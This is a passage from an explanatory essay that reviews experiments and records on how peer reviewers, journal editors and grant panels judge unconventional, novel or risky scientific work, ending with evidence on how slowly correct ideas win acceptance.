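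Their lower marks for importance are harder to defend. The bottom of that scale was "trivial even if true", so, taken literally, the scale measured how much the result would matter if it were correct. By that measure the sulphur trial deserved the higher mark, since a homeopathic remedy that worked would contradict a good deal of chemistry. Perhaps the reviewers ignored the wording and counted the chance that the result was right as part of its importance, which would be reasonable, or perhaps they just disliked the subject. A separate question about how likely the result was to be true would have distinguished these explanations.

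The only legitimate reason for an implausible result to lower a reviewer's opinion of a study is that it makes an unreported problem more likely, such as a mislabelled bottle or patients who guessed which pill they had. A reviewer can fairly ask for extra checks. But doubting that the study was carried out as described is no reason to call its design bad.

An older experiment was less reassuring. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical outlook, and they rated the methods in those manuscripts as worse. The nutrition researchers may have behaved differently because most of them have little personal stake in homeopathy, whereas Mahoney's reviewers had a school of thought to defend. That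 would support the career explanation, but only weakly, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

### Distance from the reviewer and distance from the field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, used a real grant competition to test how a proposal's distance from an evaluator's own work affects its score. An American medical school called for short proposals on endocrine disease and received 150. The team gave each of 142 medical researchers 15 randomly chosen proposals, with the names removed, to score for likely impact from 1 to 10. A librarian had tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, which the team used to measure how far it lay from each evaluator's own publications. They also measured its novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in some 21 million published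 articles.

Evaluators close to a proposal's topic scored it lower than distant evaluators did, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers undervalued work outside their specialty. Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave 0.37 points more than those who had, and the gap between the nearest and the most distant evaluator was about one point. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the difference must come from the evaluators and not from the proposals. Distant evaluators' scores were also no more scattered than those of close evaluators, though they should have been if distance simply made people guess.

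Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's flaws. The choice of judge matters. When the team ranked the 150 proposals by the score of the evaluator with the closest expertise instead of by the average score, a typical proposal moved about 32 places, though part of that movement is noise from relying on one person.

Boudreau and colleagues have weaker evidence on novelty, because researchers can't assign novelty at random. With controls for the topic, the author's record and the format of the proposal, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. Without controls, the difference was 0.25 points, which is within the margin of error. They argue that the controls reveal an effect that other features had hidden, and the estimate stayed about the same or grew when they added more controls.

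That may be right, but the team had the full controls for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is about 50 proposals, a small sample for separating the effect of novelty from those of topic, author and length all at once. The penalty also fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score. The team accept that they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to score them lower.

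The same data gave little support to the career explanation. If evaluators were guarding their territory, they should have been hardest on highly novel proposals close to their own work, because those were the likeliest rivals, but they were not. Senior evaluators, who had more to protect, responded to closeness much as junior ones did. These tests are indirect, since nobody recorded whether a given proposal threatened a given evaluator's research. The proposals were also only six-page ideas competing for a $2,500 prize, so they threatened very few careers.

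### Weaknesses and promise

Reviewers may penalize unconventional ideas because their risks are more visible, rather than because they are unconventional. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, kept a proposal's novelty fixed and varied its risks. They recruited 605 people who had reviewed for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, or for agencies that review in the same way. These recruits were about one in twenty of the scientists they emailed.

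Each participant read two summaries like those a lead reviewer gives a panel. One described an excellent proposal with no weaknesses. The other used the same wording about innovation but added a weakness in the research plan, the investigator's experience, or both.

When the investigator was the only weakness, 65% of participants gave the weaker proposal a worse overall score than the flawless one. The share was 79% when only the plan was weak and 88% when both were. In the full statistical model, the stated weaknesses multiplied the odds of a worse score by 15 to 36, but these estimates are very rough. For the investigator alone, the data are compatible with anything from 3 to 66.

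Reviewers are right to mark a proposal down for a real weakness. It is more troubling that once the summary mentioned a risk, their ratings of the proposal's innovation hardly affected its overall score. For the flawless proposal, each point worse on innovation multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.2. For the proposals with weaknesses, the multiplier works out at between about 0.9 and 1.2, where 1 would mean that innovation made no difference.

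The wording probably contributed, because the risk was concrete (if the treatment proved toxic in the first stage, the later stages could not go ahead), while the benefit was only a "high potential for translational impact". But real unconventional proposals are likely to have the same imbalance, because it is easier to name what might go wrong with an untried method than what it might lead to. This resembles Graham's observation that new ideas look weak at first, and it can happen even when critics aren't trying to seem clever.

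Reviewers can also pick up a poor opinion of a proposal from one another. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in two medical grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, evaluators were usually shown an invented range of scores attributed to "other reviewers" and could then revise their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores like their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The scales ran to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other.

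Some of that gap comes from the design, because an evaluator who had already given a top score could never see a higher one. Among the 430 middling scores, where evaluators could see either higher or lower scores, the average changes were nearly equal, at 0.63 down and 0.56 up. When the team compared evaluators who had started from the same middling score, the gap widened to 0.66 down and 0.50 up. Some of the asymmetry is probably real, but less than the headline figures suggest.

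The evaluators' written reasons fit this. When evaluators had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments concerned the merits of the proposal, and many had gone back and found further faults. When they had seen higher scores, 74% of their comments concerned its merits, and more of them simply wrote that they stood by their judgement.

Lane and colleagues did not vary how unconventional the proposals were, so their result is not evidence of a bias against strange ideas. It does show how gates can stop being independent, since some reviewers who saw a lower score looked for reasons to agree with it. The reviewers were anonymous to one another, so a wish to impress an audience can't explain this, though a wish to feel competent might.

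*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) found that scientists gave no extra weight to bad reviewer scores in a different task. The NIH mostly funds proposals in order of their average score. Carson and colleagues asked 313 scientists who had held NIH grants to rank real projects for funding, four at a time, each shown with thirty invented reviewer scores. Replacing a middling score with the worst possible one lowered a project's chances by almost exactly as much as replacing it with the best possible one raised them.

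The scientists also departed from the averaging rule by slightly preferring projects that reviewers disagreed about. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance in the scores. Increasing disagreement by one standard deviation raised the chance of choosing a project by 1.8 percentage points, while increasing the average score by one standard deviation raised it by 18 points. The preference for disputed projects was stronger when the project was close to the scientist's own research. In a companion experiment with 250 other scientists, those who had to cut a project from their list tended to drop one that reviewers had disagreed about.

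Applying the whole sample's preferences to several sets of real and invented scores would change about one funding decision in twenty, while using only the preferences of the scientists closest to each topic would change about one in ten.

These specialists may look more adventurous than the harsh ones in the endocrine competition partly because they had a different job. Boudreau's evaluators looked for merits and faults in a proposal, while Carson's chose among projects that others had already scored, and a person can be severe about a project's faults and still think it worth the risk. Carson's specialists were also volunteers, from the roughly 9% who answered the invitation, and were not allocating real money. If their preference is genuine, though, some of what looks like scientists' hostility to divisive ideas comes from averaging their scores, which treats a project that everyone finds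 fairly good as equal to one that half the panel loves and half dislikes.

### Unease about creative ideas

Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo tested whether people dislike creativity without admitting it. In a laboratory experiment published in *Psychological Science* in 2012, they made some participants feel uncertain by telling them that a lottery would decide whether they earned extra money. Participants said they valued creative ideas. But in a timed sorting test, which measures how readily people pair one group of words with pleasant or unpleasant ones, those who felt uncertain were quicker than the comparison group to pair words about creativity with unpleasant words. In a second experiment, the team nudged some participants to be less tolerant of uncertainty, and these participants saw less creativity in a design for a running shoe that adjusted its fabric to keep the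 foot cool.

In 2014 Mueller, Cheryl Wakslak and Viswanathan Krishnan reported three more studies. People thinking concretely and practically rated an inventive idea as less creative than people thinking abstractly did, but the two groups rated an uninventive idea similarly. This supports the general claim that frame of mind affects whether people recognise creativity. But the studies used a different method from the 2012 work and Mueller led both teams, so they don't independently replicate the 2012 result.

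A running shoe is very different from a claim that most of a field thinks false, and nothing depended on the participants' ratings. Timed association tests also predict behavior poorly. Still, the experiments suggest that people find uncertainty unpleasant in itself, a motive the five explanations leave out. Reviewers could therefore dislike a very novel proposal even if they understood it fully and it threatened none of their interests. The penalty Boudreau reported for the most novel fifth of proposals would fit this motive, if the penalty is real.

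### How much is chance

Sometimes there is no motive behind a rejection, though people whose work is rejected tend to look for one. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have twice measured how far its decisions on papers depend on who reviews them. In 2014, two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). When the experiment was repeated in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Two committees choosing papers at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35% of them.

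In 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient, using the committees' notes on which decisions were borderline.

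| Papers each committee would accept | Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee rejects | The same figure if both drew lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3% | 89% | 97% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16% | 63% | 84% |
| Those actually accepted | 23% | 51% | 77% |
| Those accepted plus borderline rejections | 34% | 43% | 66% |

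The committees' choices were closer to random when selection was stricter. For talks, the most selective category, they picked 29 and 25 papers, with only three in common. Organisers choose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience, so that row probably exaggerates the disagreement about quality, but the next row shows the same tendency.

Authors seldom expect chance to play this large a part. In a survey at the same conference, the median author put a paper's probability of acceptance at about 70%, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. An author who was that confident and is then rejected will be too quick to blame prejudice. Co-authors also disagreed with one another when they ranked the papers they had written together, differing about a third of the time over which was better.

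Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to reviewers' individual opinions. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as the sum of three parts,

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is the reviewer's general leniency and *ε* is what this reviewer alone thinks of this paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave the three parts variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, then, half of the variation in scores was private opinion. Averaging over several reviewers should cancel a good part of it, but in their simulation a second committee with three reviewers per paper still rejected nearly four in ten of the papers that the first had accepted.

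Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Review scores had no detectable relation to citations among the accepted papers, but among the rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores had more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and the narrow range of scores among the accepted papers would weaken any correlation. With those reservations, the result supports a filter that removes only the weakest papers over one that tries to pick the best.

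Agreement between committees would not prove that they were fair. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. If both NeurIPS committees disliked unconventional papers, the papers rejected for that reason would go unnoticed among the 462 that both rejected.

### What the experiments leave open

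All of these experiments measured scores, rankings or decisions, and none measured tone. They are evidence about why reviewers mark unconventional work down, but they apply to ridicule only if it has the same causes, which nobody has shown.

The low odds that an unconventional idea is right best explain why reviewers mark such ideas down. This explanation accounts for reviewers who doubted a homeopathic result but gave its methods much the same marks as a conventional study's, and it may account for part of the penalty on novelty. The other half of the explanation, the burden of checking such ideas, is untested. None of these teams gave some referees a quick way to test a claim, or a stack of bad submissions to read first, to see whether their patience changed.

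Reviewers don't judge work too harshly for being far from their own specialty, at least among medical researchers in one university. Distance from everything already published may well lower scores, but the evidence for that rests on one set of statistical controls. Risk gives a firmer reason to expect trouble for unconventional proposals, because Gallo and Schmaling assigned the weaknesses at random, and reviewers who saw them gave little credit for innovation.

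The evidence on career defence is mixed, since Mahoney's reviewers behaved as that explanation predicts and Boudreau's did not. A proper test would send people some papers that contradict their own published claims and some that contradict somebody else's. The nearest substitute is to look at what happens to a field after one of its leading scientists dies.

These experiments are a weak test of whether critics want to look clever, because nearly every reviewer worked in private, with only an editor or a grant office to impress. Amabile's readers admired harsh critics, but an experiment on Graham's claim would have to randomise whether critics had an audience and count their insults as well as the scores they gave.

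None of these experiments can detect Trammell's process, because their reviewers read what the organisers send them, and the process concerns people who never open the paper. To detect it, researchers would have to pay a random sample of sceptics to study an unconventional idea thoroughly, then compare their opinions with those of people who had chosen to study it. Where a subject has become disreputable, as cold fusion has, recruiting would be difficult, since some sceptics would not want colleagues to know they had taken part.

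## What the records of journals and grant agencies show

Most of these experiments asked reviewers to score invented or very short proposals, with little at stake. Journals and funding agencies keep records of real decisions, and a few have let outsiders study them. These records cover far more cases than any experiment. But nobody assigned the papers to authors or institutions at random, so a kind of work that fares badly may have been worse.

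### The fourteen most-cited papers

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts sent in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. They published their results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2015. The three medical journals accepted 62 of the manuscripts, 757 came out elsewhere, and the remaining 189 either changed beyond recognition or disappeared. About ten years after submission, the team counted how often other papers had cited each published paper. The three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them by desk rejection, in which an editor refuses a manuscript without sending it to outside reviewers.

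The rejection of all 14 of the most-cited papers looks worse than it is, because the journals had rejected more than 92% of the papers that eventually came out. If acceptance had nothing to do with later citations, all 14 would be rejects about one time in three (0.924^14 ≈ 0.33), and on average only one would be an accepted paper. Clancy notes in *What does peer review know?* that the journals accepted the fifteenth most-cited paper. The desk rejections are no more surprising. Of the 1,008 manuscripts, 772 (77%) received a desk rejection from at least one journal, so 14 drawn at random would include ten or eleven desk rejections.

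The result is therefore no evidence that editors are biased against outstanding papers, though it does suggest that they are not very good at spotting them. If an accepted paper had been three times as likely as a rejected one to reach the top 14, the journals would have rejected all 14 only about 5% of the time. If it had been twice as likely, the figure would have been 12%, which is too high to rule out a twofold difference.

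The journals did better across the whole set of papers. Accepted papers received more citations on average, although some of that advantage comes from appearing in a famous journal. Comparing only rejected papers largely avoids this problem, and those that editors had sent to reviewers got more citations than those rejected without review. Papers with better reviewer scores also tended to get more citations, though Clancy calls the correlation pretty weak.

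Siler wondered whether the desk rejections meant that editors were scared of unconventional research. Fiona Godlee, who then edited *The BMJ*, replied that they were not necessarily mistakes, since a clinical journal may turn down an excellent biotechnology study that is of no use to its readers. Citation counts can't settle the question, because a much-cited paper may not have conflicted with anyone's beliefs when it was submitted.

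The rejections did not delay the successful papers for long. According to Clancy, every highly cited paper came out elsewhere within 500 days of its submission to one of the three journals. Journals' mistakes were apparently independent enough that others accepted these papers. But a paper that every journal refused would be among the 189 that disappeared, with no citations to count.

### What became of other rejected work

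Studies of other journals also suggest that rejected papers are usually weaker. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected papers received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually took them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* covers a single journal, the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Its own articles averaged 34 citations, while its rejects published elsewhere averaged 14. Journal prestige can't explain that gap, because 57% of the rejects ended up in journals with a higher impact factor (the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive). Even so, 38% of those received more citations than the average article that the rejecting journal published in the same year.

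Funders seldom learn what would have become of the projects they turned down. The NIH got an unusual chance to find out in 2009, when a government stimulus package gave it $1.7 billion for research it would not normally have funded. Clancy describes how Park, Lee and Kim compared these grants with ordinary ones in 2015. The ordinary grants produced 13% more publications and had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5%, against 4% for the stimulus grants.

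So the NIH's reviewers had ranked the two groups correctly, but the projects they had rejected were still more than half as likely to produce a hit as the ones they had chosen. The NIH presumably spent the extra money on the better rejected projects, so typical ones might have done worse. But at least near the cutoff, the panels were turning away projects not much less promising than the ones they funded.

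### Quality and status at *Science*

In *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger record of 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. *Science* accepted 6.1% of its submissions and *Science Advances* 10.5%.

At *Science*, an editor first discards the papers that are clearly unsuitable and sends most of the rest to a board of outside scientists, who quickly score them from 1 to 10. The editor then decides which ones go to reviewers. The Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances* reports that of 68,047 submissions to *Science*, 47,292 reached the board, 11,845 reached reviewers, and 4,181 were accepted. Editors rejected about 83% of submissions without full review, compared with about 74% at *Science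 Advances*. Reviewing every submission to *Science* would have required nearly six times as many reviews.

Some desk rejections do not reflect a judgement of the work. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter in which a journal refused a manuscript because submissions had outgrown its reviewing capacity. Neither the authors nor anyone who later counts such a rejection learns anything about the paper from it.

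Acceptance rates at *Science* varied greatly with who the authors were. The journal accepted 11.6% of papers whose corresponding author (the one who deals with the journal) worked at an institution in the top fifth for prestige, and 3.4% of those from the bottom two fifths. The rate was 9.9% for papers with ten or more authors and 3.3% for those with five or fewer. It was 8.3% for corresponding authors in the United States or Canada and 2.5% for those in China. The gap between men (6.4%) and women (5.3%) was much smaller.

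The data fit two explanations of the prestige gap. Researchers at rich universities have better equipment and more colleagues to criticise their drafts, so their papers may be better. Or editors may treat a well-known institution as a sign of quality and judge the same paper more favourably. Fair editors would accept 11.6% of the papers from leading institutions and 3.4% of the others if those were the shares that deserved publication, but biased editors could accept the same shares even if the two groups of papers were equally good.

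After allowing for topic, team size, region and gender, the advantage of the most prestigious institutions was about a third as large in the decision after review as at the editors' first screening. This may be because reviewers pay closer attention to the paper itself than editors do. But Zhang and colleagues note that selection could have caused the same pattern. If editors are harder on papers from obscure universities, the ones they let through will be unusually good, and the gap will narrow even if reviewers are as prejudiced as the editors.

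Economists sometimes test for prejudice by checking whether people who face a higher bar do better once they have cleared it. At *Science*, papers from leading institutions still had some advantage after review. That would be good evidence that papers from other institutions had not faced a higher bar, if the later judgement were independent. But the same editors made the final decision, and the reviewers could see the authors' names, so prejudice could have affected both stages.

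Zhang and colleagues found that, among corresponding authors based in the United States, those with Chinese surnames did worse at nearly every stage than those with other surnames. This comparison removes differences between countries, but the two groups may still differ in seniority or in how interested journal editors are in their subjects.

Zhang told the University of Vermont that quality and status probably both play a part, and called for experiments that hide authors' names. The team calculated that *Science* could detect effects half as large as the team had estimated by hiding the names on about a third of a year's submissions. LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues disclose in *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes* that one of them, Aaron Clauset, is a deputy editor at *Science Advances*, but the data are public, so others can check the analysis.

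Data from journals that let authors choose anonymity can't replace an experiment. *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model* (2018) covers journals whose authors could choose to have their names hidden from reviewers. Among papers from the most prestigious institutions, editors sent 38% of the signed ones to review but only 14% of those whose authors had chosen anonymity. Either editors thought less of papers whose authors chose anonymity, or authors preferred to sign their best work.

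### Risk and novelty in NIH renewals

A filter might use prestige as a rough sign, but prestige is not the same as unconventionality. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) addresses the question more directly by examining the work itself. It studies the R01, the standard NIH grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory, which the holder can compete to renew when it ends. The data cover 103,164 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015, of which the NIH renewed 45%.

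The NIH keeps rejected applications confidential, so Azoulay and Greenblatt had to infer how risky a project was from the papers it had already produced. They used four measures of risk and controlled for factors including the investigator's age, record and institution. The table compares the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest tenths of grants with those of the grants in between.

| Measure | What counts as risky | Safest tenth, against the middle | Riskiest tenth, against the middle | Gap between the extremes |
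|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 5.1 points higher | 4.4 points lower | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 8.9 points higher | 2.2 points lower | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to the investigator | 4.1 points higher | 2.8 points lower | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no other funded scientist in the area proposed | 2.7 points higher | 1.3 points lower | 4.0 points |

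The renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was 9.5% to 24.4% lower, in relative terms, than for the safest tenth, depending on the measure. But on all four measures, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest lost. The most disruptive grants even did better than slightly less disruptive ones. These figures fit a reward for predictable work at least as well as a penalty for risky work.

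Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a project as novel if its papers combined topics that were first combined within the previous three years. Novel projects won renewal more often, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risky projects. The two conclude that researchers should stop using novelty as a stand-in for risk, since a project can be new without being likely to fail.

The renewal result seems to contradict Boudreau's endocrine competition, in which the most novel proposals scored lowest. Both can be true, because every project in the renewal data had already passed a first panel, which was more selective. In 2015, the NIH funded 16.1% of new R01 applications but 34.5% of renewal applications. If first panels are hard on novel proposals, the ones they fund will be strong and therefore more likely to be renewed.

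Azoulay and Greenblatt concede that some penalty for risk may be justified. Scientists tend to be overconfident about their own projects, so a funder who discounts bold plans may only be correcting for that. A higher bar may also benefit society by screening out failures nobody would learn from. Public agencies have a less noble reason to penalize risk as well, since they have to show politicians steady results.

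They still give two reasons to think the penalty is excessive. First, on most measures it was larger for novel subjects and for scientists with their first R01, where a panel knows least about what a project might be worth and so should be more willing to explore. Second, among the grants that the NIH renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, as we would expect if risky projects had to meet a higher standard.

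The patent evidence is suggestive at best. For the extreme-outcomes measure, the relation reversed in the analysis that controlled for the grant's earlier productivity. A few great successes can also raise the average of the renewed grants even if the next risky project in line was not worth funding. The study can't establish cause, because some investigators may not have applied for renewal, and a panel that saw one good paper and several poor ones may have been judging the poor papers rather than the risk.

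### Novelty at 49 journals

Journal editors also seem to like novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined 27,323 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physics journals. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list included pairs of journals that are rarely cited together, and as conventional if its typical pairs were common. A paper could be both if it had a few unusual pairs among mostly common ones.

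The journals accepted 32% of papers on average. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. Papers that were both novel and conventional did best overall. *Cell* was an exception, because its editors favoured novel papers strongly and conventional ones less. Even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic, *Cell*'s editors accepted the most novel fifth about 18 points more often than the least novel.

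Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. That weakens the suggestion that unanimity rules screen out new ideas by accident, at least for this kind of novelty.

A serious weakness is that the team could measure novelty only in papers it could trace to a published version, so many rejected papers are missing. At *Cell*, it failed to trace 46% of the rejected papers but only 5% of the accepted ones. These gaps could make a journal seem to favour novelty when it has no preference. If a journal accepted 10% of 1,000 novel papers and 10% of 1,000 ordinary ones, the team might trace every accepted paper and 55% of the ordinary rejects, but only 40% of the novel rejects because they are harder to publish elsewhere. The journal would then seem to accept 17% of ordinary papers and 22% of novel ones.

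Nobody knows whether novel manuscripts that were rejected are harder to trace. As a check, Teplitskiy and colleagues measured novelty in the original manuscripts of some *Cell* submissions, and it predicted acceptance there too. But the 2,778 manuscripts they used to compare original and final versions had all been published somewhere, so the check does more to show that revision left novelty intact than to account for papers that could not be traced.

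If the preference is real, it has to be reconciled with the complaints about funders. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation by Gross and Bergstrom that doesn't require prejudice. Suppose experts give one remedy a 5% chance of working and another a 60% chance, and a trial comes out positive for 80% of remedies that work and 5% of those that don't. A positive trial would raise the experts' belief in the unlikely remedy from 5% to 46%, and in the likely one from 60% to 96%. The experts' belief rises slightly more for the unlikely remedy, so a journal looking for news would prefer that result. A grant panel has to choose before the trial, when the unlikely remedy has only a 9% chance of a positive result and the likely one has 50%. The same person could sensibly fund the likely remedy and publish the unlikely one.

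On this account, an unconventional idea faces the most resistance when its author asks for money to test it. That would be a real obstacle in medicine, where tests are expensive, and a minor one in mathematics. But these studies measure novelty by how unusual a mixture of journals a paper cites, so they can count a paper as novel when it contradicts nobody, and may well miss one that denies a central belief of its field but cites the same journals as everyone else.

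### What scientists choose to propose

A filter also affects ideas that never reach it, because scientists try to guess what funders want. Fast Grants, a programme that three entrepreneurs and academics set up in 2020 to fund COVID-19 research quickly, surveyed its recipients. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and 57% were spending more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

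With 81 people polled, the margin of error on the 78% is about nine points either way, which is small enough. The bigger problem is that scientists who apply to a new, fast scheme are probably more impatient with the old ones than their colleagues are. The people asking the question had also just given them money on easier terms, and respondents didn't have to act on their answers. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that the changes respondents had in mind included testing hypotheses that others think unlikely, but also more ambitious programmes and new topics, which need not be unconventional. A better test would be to give unrestricted money to randomly chosen scientists and see what they do with it.

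Since 2023, many scientists have used language models to help write proposals, which may make the proposals more like what funders already support. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained every proposal that researchers at two large American universities sent between 2021 and 2025 to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. They used the word choice in each abstract to estimate how much of it a language model had written or revised. They also measured how much the abstract's meaning differed from that of the projects the agency had funded the year before.

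Proposals with more signs of AI use were less distinctive at both agencies. At the NIH, among proposals by the same investigator, those with heavy AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with light use. There was no such difference at the NSF. Among published awards, NIH grants with heavier AI use also led to about 5% more papers, but no more of the highly cited ones.

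The loss of distinctiveness seems to come partly from the projects themselves. When the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, their distinctiveness barely changed. This suggests that people who use AI more propose more typical projects, or that people choose more typical projects when they use it.

Qian and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The correlations don't show that the NIH rewarded the proposals for being typical, since clearer writing alone could have raised the odds. Similar proposals at the NSF were equally typical but gained no advantage. Qian told Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that the team could only speculate about why NIH reviewers preferred such proposals. One possibility was that the reviewers favour incremental projects that are easy to carry out and yield several papers.

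### What citations and renewals miss

Review scores may fail to predict citations because reviewers aren't trying to predict them. Clancy describes a study of 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s, in which review scores had no detectable relation to later citations. Hardly any of the reviewers' comments were about the work's likely impact, and most gave general impressions or assessed the soundness of the argument. Soundness matters, but citations don't measure it. Some of the most-cited papers in science describe useful laboratory methods, and researchers may cite a paper because they think it is wrong.

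Renewal data are also a poor guide to what happens to ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an estimate that an NIH grant adds only about one publication over five years, partly because scientists who are turned down find money elsewhere. Some ideas may therefore survive the loss of a grant with little delay. But a laboratory that keeps its grant by dropping its strangest project counts as a success in the renewal data.

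The difficulty is greater for unconventional ideas, because the people who cite papers are largely the people who review them. Teplitskiy and colleagues find it reassuring that reviewers and citers seem to apply consistent criteria, and for most papers it probably is. But if nearly everyone in a field wrongly believes a claim is absurd, reviewers will reject the paper and other scientists will ignore it when it comes out somewhere obscure. Anyone who later checked the journal's decisions against citations would count the rejection as correct.

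## How long correct ideas wait: evidence from deaths, ages and citations

Citation counts can't reveal a good idea while the whole field thinks it absurd. If the field later changes its mind, we can ask how long that took and what caused it. The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because it convinces those opponents. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time".

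Planck drew the lesson from his own struggle to get his work on the second law of thermodynamics accepted. The sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that the episode fits the lesson badly. Little more than ten years passed between Planck's first failed attempts and general acceptance. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win the others over, was fourteen years older.

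### What Planck's claim predicts

Suppose that scientific careers last 35 years, that a field has equal numbers of people at every stage, and that nobody changes their mind but every newcomer accepts the new idea. One scientist in 35 retires or dies each year, so half the field accepts the idea after about 17 years and everyone does after 35. A growing field would reach the halfway point sooner, because newcomers would outnumber the people leaving. The holdouts would nearly all be old. If acceptance spreads much faster than this in a field of stable size, some existing members must have been persuaded.

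Studies of the question have reached conflicting results. In *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, Sobchuk and Beheim (2025) attribute this partly to some researchers counting only the arrival of new people and others only the departure of old ones. They measured the two separately in 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. The topics of novels changed more through turnover among authors than through authors changing their own topics, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. This is weak evidence about scientists, because novelists don't have to agree on anything, but it suggests that a field can change through recruitment while its old members are still alive and unconvinced.

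### Age and the acceptance of new theories

In a 1978 article in *Science*, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond used the reception of Darwin's theory to test Planck's claim. They compared the ages of 67 British scientists in 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, with when they accepted that species evolve. The minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Among those who accepted it within the decade, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. Overall, age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

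So Planck was right that the last holdouts would be older scientists, but evolution won mainly because scientists changed their minds. Most of the scientists studied accepted it within ten years, a period in which the simple model above would have replaced only about two-sevenths of the field. Diamond later found that age was also a weak factor in economic historians' acceptance of cliometrics, the use of statistics and economic theory in history.

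Messeri's own study covered plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust is made of large moving plates. He went through the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year each began to assume in their work that continents move. The few who had done so by 1963 were, on average, 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap was 23 years for those who switched in 1964. It narrowed only after 1966, when strong evidence arrived and opinion shifted, and then reversed.

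Messeri's explanation is that supporting an idea most colleagues think disreputable can damage a career, and senior scientists can better withstand the damage. Once the idea is respectable, the risk disappears and younger scientists, who have less invested in the old view, adopt it faster. McCann found a similar pattern among the French chemists who adopted Lavoisier's oxygen theory. The earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, and the young became more receptive than the old only after 1785. Both studies rest on a handful of early converts, and the chemists may have converted because of their ties to Lavoisier. If Messeri is right, hostility to an unconventional idea most silences the young scientists whom Planck expected to support it.

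Scientists eventually accepted all these theories. The studies would miss any idea that its opponents suppressed completely, so they probably make scientists look more open-minded than they are.

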